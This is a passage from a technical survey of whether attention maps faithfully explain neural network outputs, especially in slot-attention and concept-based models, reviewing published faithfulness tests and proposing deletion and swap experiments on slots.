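The decision flips only when vector 2 is removed, even though vector 2 has the smallest weight. In real models, by contrast, vectors with higher weights generally had more impact on the decision, but the weights didn't fully identify the ones that mattered most, according to *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021).

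Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights. The search changed the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model alone, whereas a real model learns one way of computing weights together with all its other parameters. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, describe the four tests that Wiegreffe and Pinter ran:

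1. They fixed all the weights to be equal. Where this model did as well as the original, the task didn't need attention, so finding alternative weights for it proves little.
2. They trained the same model from several random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway. The variation seemed small.
3. They copied a trained model's weights into a simpler network that processes each word without its context. This network did better with the copied weights than with weights it learned itself.
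4. They trained a complete second model to make similar predictions with different weights. Those weights did poorly in the simpler network.

The last two tests are the most persuasive because they show that the original weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. The weights are therefore not just an arbitrary choice among many. But weights can be useful to a second network even if the first network's output didn't depend on them, so these tests don't fully answer Serrano and Smith.

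### Four standards for an explanation

The disagreement was partly about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace held that attention weights explain an output only if no very different set of weights could produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought this too strict, since a prediction can have more than one explanation. If a committee approves a plan by five votes to two, the votes cast explain the approval, even though a different five votes in favor would have had the same result. Serrano and Smith called their own standard relatively low because it concerned only the vectors that attention averages.

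Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, used a fourth standard, which is whether the maps improve people's trust in the model and their reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention weights correlate well with feature importance, so Jain and Wallace's first condition was roughly met. They concluded from the results that attention can't serve as an explanation.

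### Does a heavily weighted item support the output?

Attention weights are never negative, so a map can't distinguish an item that supports the output from one that counts against it. The invented example shows why. If an item has weight a and value v, and the average of everything is y, removing the item and rescaling the other weights changes the average by

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\,(y-v)$$

A vector's weight affects how much the average changes when the vector is removed, but whether the average rises or falls depends only on whether the vector's value v is below or above it. Vector 1 has the largest weight, yet removing it raises the average from 0.40 to 0.60 because its value, 0.2, is below the average.

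Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. For each input, they removed the item with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer, as it should if the item supported that answer. When confidence rose instead, they counted a violation. They also tried multiplying each weight by its gradient, meaning how the output responds to a small increase in that weight, and by only the gradient's sign or size. For these scores, which can be negative, they checked that the predicted direction was right. These are the percentages of violations:

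| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about pictures (VQA 2.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight alone | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |

Guessing the direction at random would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate of 40% for pictures is poor. Multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient helps even though it adds no sign, presumably because it picks a more influential item, and the most influential items usually support the answer. Multiplying the weights by the length of the value vectors corrects for large weights on short vectors. It still doesn't show direction, since a length can't be negative either, and in the tests it did about as badly as the weights alone.

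Removing part of an input can itself confuse a model, which might account for some of the violations. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing an item.

### Newer models

Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, studied models that transcribe or translate speech. The decoder in these models attends to vectors from an audio encoder as it generates text, much as a slot decoder attends to slots. The researchers compared the attention weights with *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. The weights captured only about 50% of the input's relevance, and at best between 52% and 75% of the saliency of the encoder's vectors.

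The encoder mixes information from neighbouring moments before the decoder attends to it, so the weights should match the encoder's vectors better than they match the original sound. If mixing were the only problem, the weights should match those vectors almost perfectly, but they still fail to account for at least a quarter of the saliency. Papi and colleagues also found better agreement when they combined heads and layers, so a plot of a single head would probably explain less.

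Some of the mismatch could come from the saliency estimates, because methods for estimating importance disagree. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs, working backwards layer by layer. Its simplest example multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and yields three sets of importance scores that no attention weights could all agree with. If the model computes (2 × 3) × 4, splitting the credit equally at each multiplication gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

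In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied large models that answer questions about pictures. They found that the deeper layers reliably attend to the part of the picture that contains the evidence, often even when the model answers incorrectly. When they used these attention weights to highlight the evidence and mask other regions, accuracy improved without retraining for models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. The weights located the evidence well, but they were often a poor explanation of the answer because the model had largely ignored that evidence.

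### Which objections apply to slots?

Slots weaken Jain and Wallace's objection on the decoder side. Their models averaged the vectors of all the words in a text, and neighbouring vectors contain overlapping information, so a model could often get the same thing from somewhere else. An image decoder may have only seven slots, and everything it takes from the picture must pass through them. (Text decoders that also read the preceding characters are a partial exception.)

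A slot decoder's output is also much more detailed than a classifier's. A classifier reduces its average to one decision, so many different weights can lead to the same decision. In the example with three vectors, any weights that keep the average above zero give the same answer. A decoder that spells "walking" one letter at a time allows fewer alternatives, because weights that swapped the slots for "walk" and "ing" would probably produce a different word. With few slots and wide heads, often only one set of weights can produce a given attention output, but Jain and Wallace's search only had to keep the prediction the same. A similar search on a slot decoder would show how much the weights can change without changing the decoder's output.

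The test with equal weights would also be easy to run. Every output position would weight all the slots equally, so the decoder would receive the same mixture at every position. If the decoder could still learn to rebuild the input from this mixture, it wouldn't need the pattern on its attention map, and the pattern would explain little about the output.

Attention weights over slots also don't show whether a slot raises or lowers the probability of an output. When a decoder writes "k", a heavily weighted slot may be making "k" less likely, and the attention map would look the same if the slot were making it more likely.

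Encoder-side maps are weaker evidence about the output because the encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the input. The decoder may also not use the information in a slot, just as the question-answering models attended to evidence without using it.

### Classifiers that add up attention

Some researchers avoid the dispute by designing the last step of the model so that the weights' contribution to the output is explicit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SCOUTER*, gave an image classifier one slot per class. A sigmoid sets each weight between 0 and 1 separately, so the slots don't compete. After three rounds of updates, the score for class l is

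$$o_l=\sum_p a_{lp}\,r_p,\qquad r_p=\sum_k F_{kp}$$

where a is the weight at position p and r is the total of the features F there, none of which are negative. Since r is the same for every class, the difference between two classes' scores comes entirely from their weights:

$$o_l-o_m=\sum_p (a_{lp}-a_{mp})\,r_p$$

The model therefore can't predict a class whose map is dark everywhere. But the brightest position may not add the most to the score, because the map doesn't show r. A weight of 0.9 where r is 0.5 adds 0.45 to the score, while a weight of 0.4 where r is 3 adds 1.2.

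Every term in a SCOUTER class score is positive, so each position can only add to the score. To show evidence against a class, Li and colleagues train a second version that multiplies the scores by −1, so the correct class gets the least attention.

The formula accounts exactly for one score on one picture, but it is less helpful for predicting what would happen if part of the picture changed. The slots collect information from the whole picture over three rounds before the model computes the final weights, so changing one position can alter the weights everywhere else.

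The maps also depend on a penalty for attending to large areas. When Li and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, the attended area shrank by more than two-thirds, with no clear trend in accuracy. In one picture of a hen, the evidence that the bird wasn't a cock moved from the neck feathers to the wattle. Each map accurately describes its own model, but the researchers' choice of penalty influenced which evidence that model used.

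This design was only slightly less accurate than an ordinary classifier on small datasets. With 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, one version scored 79.9% and the ordinary classifier scored 80.8%. Training became unstable with more than 100 classes. A later version, from *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024), still computes each class score as a sum of the features in that class's slot.

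### A sum over concepts

Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, replaced the slots for classes with learned vectors for concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Each image patch attends to the concepts, and the score for class i before the final softmax is

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_c \gamma_c\,\beta_{ci}$$

where γ is the average attention that the patches give to concept c, and β is how much the concept favours class i. The β values can be negative and are the same for every image, so they supply the sign that attention lacks.

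Rigotti and colleagues proved that setting γ to zero for one concept always lowers the probability of the class that the concept favours most. This is because the favoured class i's lead over every other class k shrinks by γ(βᵢ − βₖ), which is positive.

The guarantee holds only if the other weights stay unchanged. Suppose two concepts each have a γ of 0.5, and the first favours "sparrow" over "finch" by 1 and the second by 3. The lead for "sparrow" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2. Setting the first γ to zero reduces the lead to 1.5, consistent with the proof. But if we then rescale the weights to sum to one, as Serrano and Smith did, the second concept gets a γ of 1 and the lead rises to 3, so by this test the first concept holds "sparrow" back.

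The proof also doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. To make a concept called "wing" respond to wings, Rigotti and colleagues add a penalty for attention that differs from human labels. On pictures of everyday objects, accuracy was 61.2% both without the penalty and with the strongest one they reported, but the error in matching the labels fell from 0.246 to 0.060. The sum is equally faithful in both models, but without the penalty nothing makes a concept match its name.

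Slots raise a further difficulty because their contents change with the input. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2024) keeps the same sum but replaces the fixed concept vectors with competing slots, so the β values come from slots that the model fills anew for each image. For a single image, the proof still shows which class loses if a slot's γ is set to zero. However, slot 4 could favour "sparrow" in one image and "finch" in the next, so one label for slot 4 may not fit both.

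### What an exact sum leaves open

Some classifiers go further and use nothing except the total attention that each slot gives to the input. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), a concept's activation is its summed attention passed through a squashing function. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, do much the same for text. If A is the weight of slot m at word l, the classifier receives only

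$$t_m=\sum_l A_{ml}$$

and multiplies these totals by a table of learned numbers to get the class scores. The slots' vectors affect training but play no direct part in the final classification.

This model's classifier uses the total attention each slot gives, and the words matter only because they determined that total. Moving a slot's weights to different words leaves the total the same, so the prediction wouldn't change. The model would therefore fail Jain and Wallace's shuffling test even though its output depends directly on attention, which means that failing the test doesn't prove attention is irrelevant to a model's output.

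The meaning of each slot still has to be established separately. Sun and colleagues trained 20 slots on each of seven text datasets and had a language model judge whether each slot had a clear meaning. Between 60% and 85% did, depending on the dataset, even though the training had rewarded slots that a language model could describe. When people were shown four examples and asked which one didn't belong to the same concept, they were right 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Explanations also helped people predict the model's output, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 86.7% on news articles. These results are more encouraging than Akula and Zhu's, but the explanations came from a model trained to make its concepts understandable.

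*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) applies a similar idea to medical images. Its model has 12 slots at each of 12 encoder layers, or 144 in total. Each slot produces a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly its pattern is present, and this number times a learned weight is the slot's evidence for a diagnosis. The score for a diagnosis is exactly the sum of the evidence from all the slots, plus a constant for that diagnosis. Even with this constraint, the model was more accurate on all five datasets than the other methods tested.

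Some slot-based models show where the evidence is by spreading each slot's contribution over the picture in proportion to its attention. The resulting map adds up exactly to the slot's contribution, but so would a map made with any other weights that sum to one. If a slot contributes 2.0 and its attention over two patches is 0.7 and 0.3, the map shows 1.4 and 0.6. Swapping the two weights gives 0.6 and 1.4, which also adds up to 2.0. The exact total therefore can't confirm that the evidence came from the patches with the most attention. *FaCT* (2025) describes a model without slots that avoids this problem by tracing each concept back to the pixels through the model's own calculations.

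Huang and colleagues also tested whether single slots correspond to single features. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in their training images and on 5% of the other skin lesions. The model learned to use the dot but spread it over 12 of the 144 slots, and the set of slots changed with the random seed. Labelling any one of them "green dot" would have missed most of the effect. Huang and colleagues then sorted the slots into six groups, without changing the total score, and one side of a single group held 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma. On test images where the dot appeared on other lesions instead, removing that group raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0%. They warn, however, that no group is guaranteed to represent a single clinical variable.

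## Does removing or changing a slot confirm what the map suggests?

In the few published cases that allow a comparison, changing the slots only partly confirms the attention maps. One model's slots separated the parts of a sentence more cleanly in their attention maps than in the effects of changing them. In a language model, the layers that attended most to a compressed text had little influence on the output. Image researchers often show pictures with an object removed or swapped, but their scores tend to measure how good the new picture looks, not whether the rest of it stayed the same.

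### What each intervention tests

There are several ways to interfere with a slot, and they test different things:

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a change in the output shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | Sets the slot's vector to zero or takes the slot out | The output needed something in the slot |
| Averaging | Replaces the vector with its mean over many inputs | The output needed something specific to this input |
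| Swapping | Replaces the vector with one from another input | The slot holds some difference between the two inputs |
| Attention knockout | Stops chosen layers from attending to the slot | Those layers needed to read the slot |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, separates the first two by splitting a vector into its average μ and its deviation δ for the input x. For a slot s, this is

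$$s(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$$

Zeroing a slot removes both its average and its deviation from that average, δ, while replacing the slot with its average removes only δ. Suppose slot 12 usually covers the end of a line. Its average might encode that the line is about to end, and its deviation might encode that this line ends in "ing". If zeroing the slot ruins the last letters but replacing it with its average doesn't, the decoder needed the slot but nothing in it that was specific to this text.

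Averaging suits the character model because each of its slots has its own learned starting value. In standard Slot Attention, a slot's number has no meaning, so the average of "slot 4" over many photographs would mix dogs, skies and cars.

Swapping slots is a more demanding test than deleting them, because the researcher has to predict what will appear and not just what will disappear. Deleting the dog's slot may ruin that part of the picture for many reasons, but there are far fewer explanations if replacing it with a cat's slot produces a cat.

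### A proposed test on "cooking"

One of Behjati's published maps shows a sentence ending in "after cooking". The decoder attends to one slot while writing "cook" and to another while writing "ing". Behjati's evidence that such slots hold a stem and an ending comes from probes. The following test, which deletes and swaps the slots, is a proposal, not a published experiment.

For the deletion, run the decoder once with all the slots M and once without slot j. Both times, give it the correct preceding characters, and record how much the log-probability of each correct character xᵢ drops:

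$$\Delta_i=\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i},M)-\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i},M_{-j})$$

If the "ing" slot holds the ending, the results might look like these invented ones:

| Character | Probability with all slots | Without the "ing" slot | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| i | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.56 |
| n | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| g | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| . | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Nearly all the damage is at "i", because a decoder that has just read "cooki" can guess "ng" without any slot. Someone who expected equal damage to all three letters of "ing" would wrongly reject a correct map. It also matters that the decoder is given the correct preceding characters. If it continued from its own mistakes, one wrong letter could shift everything after it, and the slot would seem to affect the rest of the sentence.

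Two results would count against the map. If deleting the slot damages "cook" as much as "ing", the slot holds more than the ending. If deleting another slot damages the "i" more, the map points to the wrong slot for that character. A single word could produce either result by chance, so the test needs many words, with every open slot deleted in turn. The researcher can then compare the resulting table of damage by character and slot with the attention map.

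For the swap, take "it was cooking." and "it was washed." and exchange the slots that the decoder attends to while writing the endings. These are the main possibilities for the first sentence:

| The decoder writes | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| it was cooked. | The slot holds the ending and not the stem |
| it was cooking. | The slot doesn't determine the ending |
| it was washed. | The slot holds the stem as well |

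The stems differ so that the test can detect a slot that holds both the stem and the ending. Both endings start at the twelfth character, and these slots are biased toward certain positions. Repeating the swap with endings at other positions would show whether the slot holds "ed" in general or only "ed" near the twelfth character.

### A published test on sentences

Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, ran a similar test on whole words. The model encodes a sentence into four or eight vectors, which serve as its slots, and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from them. The slots gather information by ordinary attention, without competition. Felhi trained the model on sentences averaging about nine words and used a parser to find each sentence's subject, verb, direct object and prepositional object.

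Felhi then measured the link between slots and these four grammatical roles in two ways. For the encoder-side map, Felhi measured how often a slot's largest attention weight fell on a word in a given role. For the decoder, Felhi drew random values for all the slots, generated a sentence, redrew the value of one slot, generated the sentence again, and measured how often the wording of each role changed.

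Call either measure Γ, with r for the role. The score adds up, over the four roles, the gap between the slot most strongly linked to the role and the runner-up:

$$D=\sum_{r}\bigl(\Gamma_{r,\text{first}}-\Gamma_{r,\text{second}}\bigr)$$

The highest possible score is 4. These are averages over five training runs, with the same training settings throughout:

| Text and number of slots | Score from attention | Score from changing slots |
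| --- | --- | --- |
| Short descriptive sentences, four slots | 1.48 | 0.78 |
| Short descriptive sentences, eight slots | 1.34 | 0.62 |
| Yelp reviews, four slots | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Yelp reviews, eight slots | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The attention scores beat a baseline that locates each role by its usual position in the sentence. The baseline scored 0.98 on the descriptive sentences and 0.33 on the reviews. But changing the slots gave scores about half as high as the attention scores or lower, so someone who relied on the maps would have overestimated how separately the slots control the parts of a sentence. The size of the gap is less certain, because the attention score uses only each slot's largest weight, which makes the slots look more separate.

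Some of the gap also comes from the decoder. When Felhi redrew the subject's slot, "people are sitting on the beach" became "a young man is sitting on the beach", as a reader of the map would expect. But redrawing the verb's slot changed a sentence about a couple sitting on a couch into one about a couple running on a grassy field. The verb's slot may hold nothing about couches or fields. The decoder has learned to write sentences that make sense, so it also changes words that no longer fit. Felhi calls this *co-adaptation* and distinguishes it from cases where a slot itself holds information about several roles.

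Swaps had the same problem. Exchanging subjects between a sentence about a woman talking on a train and one about people sitting on the beach worked perfectly in both directions. But exchanging objects between the train sentence and one about a man playing with his dog turned the train sentence into "a man is playing the guitar with a goal", which changed the subject and verb too.

A change outside the expected words therefore does not by itself refute a map. Looking only at cases where the new verb fits the old object could separate the two causes. If the object still changes in those cases, the slot probably holds information about it.

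### Blocking attention at chosen layers

An attention knockout leaves the slot's vector unchanged but stops some layers from reading it. This is usually done by setting the slot's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. This also divides every other weight by 1 − a, where a is the slot's original weight.

Tarasov and colleagues used knockouts in *Progressive Cramming*, their 2026 study of how much text a single vector can hold. They kept a language model fixed and optimised one input vector until the model reproduced a given text from it. In some layers, this vector received 20% to 60% of the attention. From the attention map, one would expect those layers to contribute most to recovering the text.

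The knockouts on Llama-3.1-8B contradicted this. The layers that attended most to the vector had little effect on the output, while the early layers were responsible for the reconstruction. The early layers also caused a loss of accuracy on other tasks. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage, accuracy fell from 61.91% to 40.80%.

The small effect of removing the vector in the high-attention layers is especially surprising because knockouts disturb those layers the most. Removing a vector with 60% of the weight makes every other weight in that head 2.5 times as large, compared with 1.25 times for a vector with 20%. Perhaps the early layers had already copied what the model needed to other positions, and later layers used the vector mainly as an attention sink. Whatever the reason, a plot of the layer with the strongest attention would have pointed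 readers to the wrong part of the model.

Blocking one layer at a time can miss an effect if the next layer can read the same information. A thorough test would also block growing groups of layers, starting once from the first layer and once from the last.

*Progressive Cramming* has limited relevance to slots because it uses a single vector, optimised separately for each text, and so has no division of the text among slots to confirm or refute. The model also never learned to use such vectors, so the optimisation may exploit the model's early layers in ways that slots trained together with a decoder would not.

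### Do changes stay inside the mask?

In image models whose decoder turns each slot into its own picture and mask, each output pixel is an average of the slots' pictures, weighted by their masks. Deleting a slot therefore works like removing an item from an attention-weighted average. Where the slot's mask is 0.02, the pixel changes by only about 2% of the difference between the finished picture and the slot's own picture. Large changes can occur only inside the mask, whatever the slot encodes, so finding them there is no evidence about its contents.

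A Transformer decoder has no such guarantee, because it can combine several slots at every pixel. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) measures this mixing with gradients. For each pixel, it calculates how strongly the output responds to a small change in each slot. The *Jacobian interaction score* (JIS) is the leading slot's share of the total response, averaged over pixels. A score of 100% means that only one slot affects each pixel. The study also gives each pixel to its leading slot and compares the resulting masks with the true objects, using the same ARI score as for ordinary masks. These are the results on CLEVR6:

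| Encoder | Decoder | Mask score (ARI) | JIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot Attention | Each slot separately | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention | Transformer | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer | Transformer, with attention penalty | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer | Transformer, with information limit | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer | Transformer, with both | 96.5 | 83.8 |

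The first two models have almost equally good masks, but in the second, more than a third of a typical pixel's response comes from slots other than the leading one. Changing the dog's slot in such a model could well alter the ball, and the masks would not show this risk.

The attention penalty in the table discourages output positions from attending to more than one slot, so it should make the decoder-side map sparser. On CLEVR6, the penalty alone didn't make pixels depend on fewer slots, but on a simpler dataset of flat shapes it raised the JIS from 57.0 to 73.8. Limiting how much information the slots could hold worked better on both datasets. These results are another reason not to take a sparse decoder-side map as proof that each part of the output depends on one slot.

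Some effects outside the mask are correct, however. Objects in CLEVR6 cast shadows and reflect each other, so removing a purple cylinder should also remove its reflection from a golden cube. The decoder with a JIS of 95.3 failed to reproduce these reflections. (The gradients also measure only small changes, and deleting a slot is a large one.)

### Recombining slots from different photographs

Nguyen and colleagues go further and edit real photographs with their model, CODA. They discard a slot to remove an object, or exchange slots between photographs to replace one. They show these edits as pictures. For numbers, they mixed slots at random between COCO photographs and scored the resulting pictures with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better:

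| Model | FID, original slots | FID, mixed slots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent Slot Diffusion | 35.54 | 167.23 |
| SlotDiffusion | 19.45 | 64.21 |
| SlotAdapt | 10.86 | 40.57 |
| CODA | 10.65 | 31.03 |

SlotAdapt and CODA reconstruct the original photographs about equally well, but CODA does better when the slots are mixed, so good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee that slots work outside their original combination. All four models do much worse with mixed slots, though some of this decline is unavoidable because a random mixture might contain two skies and no ground.

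CODA's training also included slot swaps. Nguyen and colleagues replaced half of an image's slots with slots from another image and rewarded the slot module when the decoder then did worse at reconstructing the original. This pushes the slots to hold information that the decoder needs, so the training itself encourages the output to change when slots are swapped.

They started both images from the same random slot values, a precaution that would improve any swap test. A slot's starting value is correlated with the object it ends up attending to, so swapping slots that started from the same values is less likely to leave a picture without a background.

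FID can't show whether a swap changed the right part of the picture, because a mixed picture could look realistic even if replacing the dog also changed the sofa. A simple measure would be the share of the total pixel change that falls inside the slot's mask. If the mask covers 20% of the picture and 90% of the change is inside it, the edit is mostly local. If only 25% is inside, the slot affects the whole picture almost evenly. Shadows and reflections would lower the share a little, so a researcher should examine them separately.

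### Deletion can create unfamiliar inputs

A decoder may fail after a deletion only because it has never received such an input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which removes components of language models, notes that zero is an arbitrary value and not necessarily a neutral one, so it repeats its main experiments with averages in place of zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also notes that zeros and random noise can take a model far from its usual internal states, and favors averages or values from other inputs.

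Replacing a slot with its average can also give the decoder an unfamiliar input. If one entry of a slot is +1 for red cubes and −1 for blue ones, its average over many images is 0, which may not match any cube the decoder has ever drawn. Swapping in slots from other images avoids this because every replacement is a real slot. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such *resampling* as probably the most principled choice, and notes that averaging measures the effect of one average vector, while resampling averages the effects of many real vectors. The combination of slots can still be strange, as Felhi's swapped sentences show.

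Zeros aren't always the most harmful replacement, either. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting internal signals to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes a method that searches for the constant that harms the model least. If even this constant ruins the output, the damage can't be due to a poor choice of constant.

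The character model is unusually well suited to zeroing because its decoder already receives zeroed slots during training. The gates open and close partly at random, and Behjati and Henderson leave closed slots in the decoder's input as zeros. A slot whose gate almost never closed would be an exception, since the decoder would rarely have received it as zeros.

Image models without gates aren't trained with slots missing. When the dog's slot is removed from a separate-slot decoder, the other slots have to fill the area the dog covered. Training scored only the finished picture, where the dog hid that area, so the background slot got little training on what belongs there. A strange patch in that area is therefore poor evidence about what the dog's slot contained.

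*Thinking Sparks!* therefore treats a large effect from zeroing only as evidence that the model relies on the component when compared with removing it completely. Averaging may avoid strange inputs, but the researchers still used zeroing because the practical forms of averaging they tried often couldn't distinguish well between groups of attention heads.

### Redundant slots hide each other's effects

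Deleting a slot may also have little effect even when the decoder uses that slot. Suppose that slots 1 and 2 both hold "ing", the decoder gives each a weight of 0.45, and an unrelated slot gets the remaining 0.10. If a researcher deletes slot 1 and the other weights rise proportionally to sum to 1, slot 2 gets 0.45/0.55, or 82%, compared with the 90% that the two copies had together. The decoder receives nearly the same mixture as before and will probably still write "ing". Deleting only slot 2 has the same result, so both slots would seem unnecessary, although deleting both would remove the ending.

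Testing whether slots back each other up requires deleting them in pairs. If deleting two slots together does much more damage than the sum of deleting each alone, they are probably backups for each other. With 20 open slots there are 190 pairs, which is manageable for a small model. Tests that remove larger blocks of compression tokens, like those in *Fwd2Bot* and *VisCo*, are less likely to miss redundancy but can't attribute the damage to a single token.

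A text decoder can also use the preceding characters to make up for a removed or changed slot, so rare names and misspelled words would make better test cases than common endings.

### How much damage would a random slot do?

A large effect from deleting a slot means little if deleting any other slot would have the same effect. Basu and Chakraborty's ICE tests, which compare an explanation's words with random ones, show why a random baseline matters. In 18 of the 56 English combinations they tested by deleting words, the explanation was *anti-faithful*, meaning that its words did worse than random ones. Without the random sets, these explanations might have seemed merely weak. The results also depended on how the words were removed, so Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two removal methods and treating disagreement between them as real uncertainty about the explanation.

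The same approach would work for slots. If a sentence has 20 open slots and the map is useless, the slot it indicates for "ing" should be the most damaging one to delete in about one word out of 20. If that slot is the most damaging for most words, the map clearly contains information about what the output depends on. Comparing it with the slots for neighbouring characters is a harder test, because these slots tend to sit at certain positions and a map could beat chance by identifying only the right region of the line.

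Basu and Chakraborty note that their tests measure whether the prediction changes, not the mechanism inside the model. A second intervention would help clarify the mechanism in the "cooking" example. If zeroing the slot ruins "ing" but swapping in the slot from "washed" doesn't produce "ed", the decoder needs the slot to write the ending, but the slot may not determine which ending the decoder writes.
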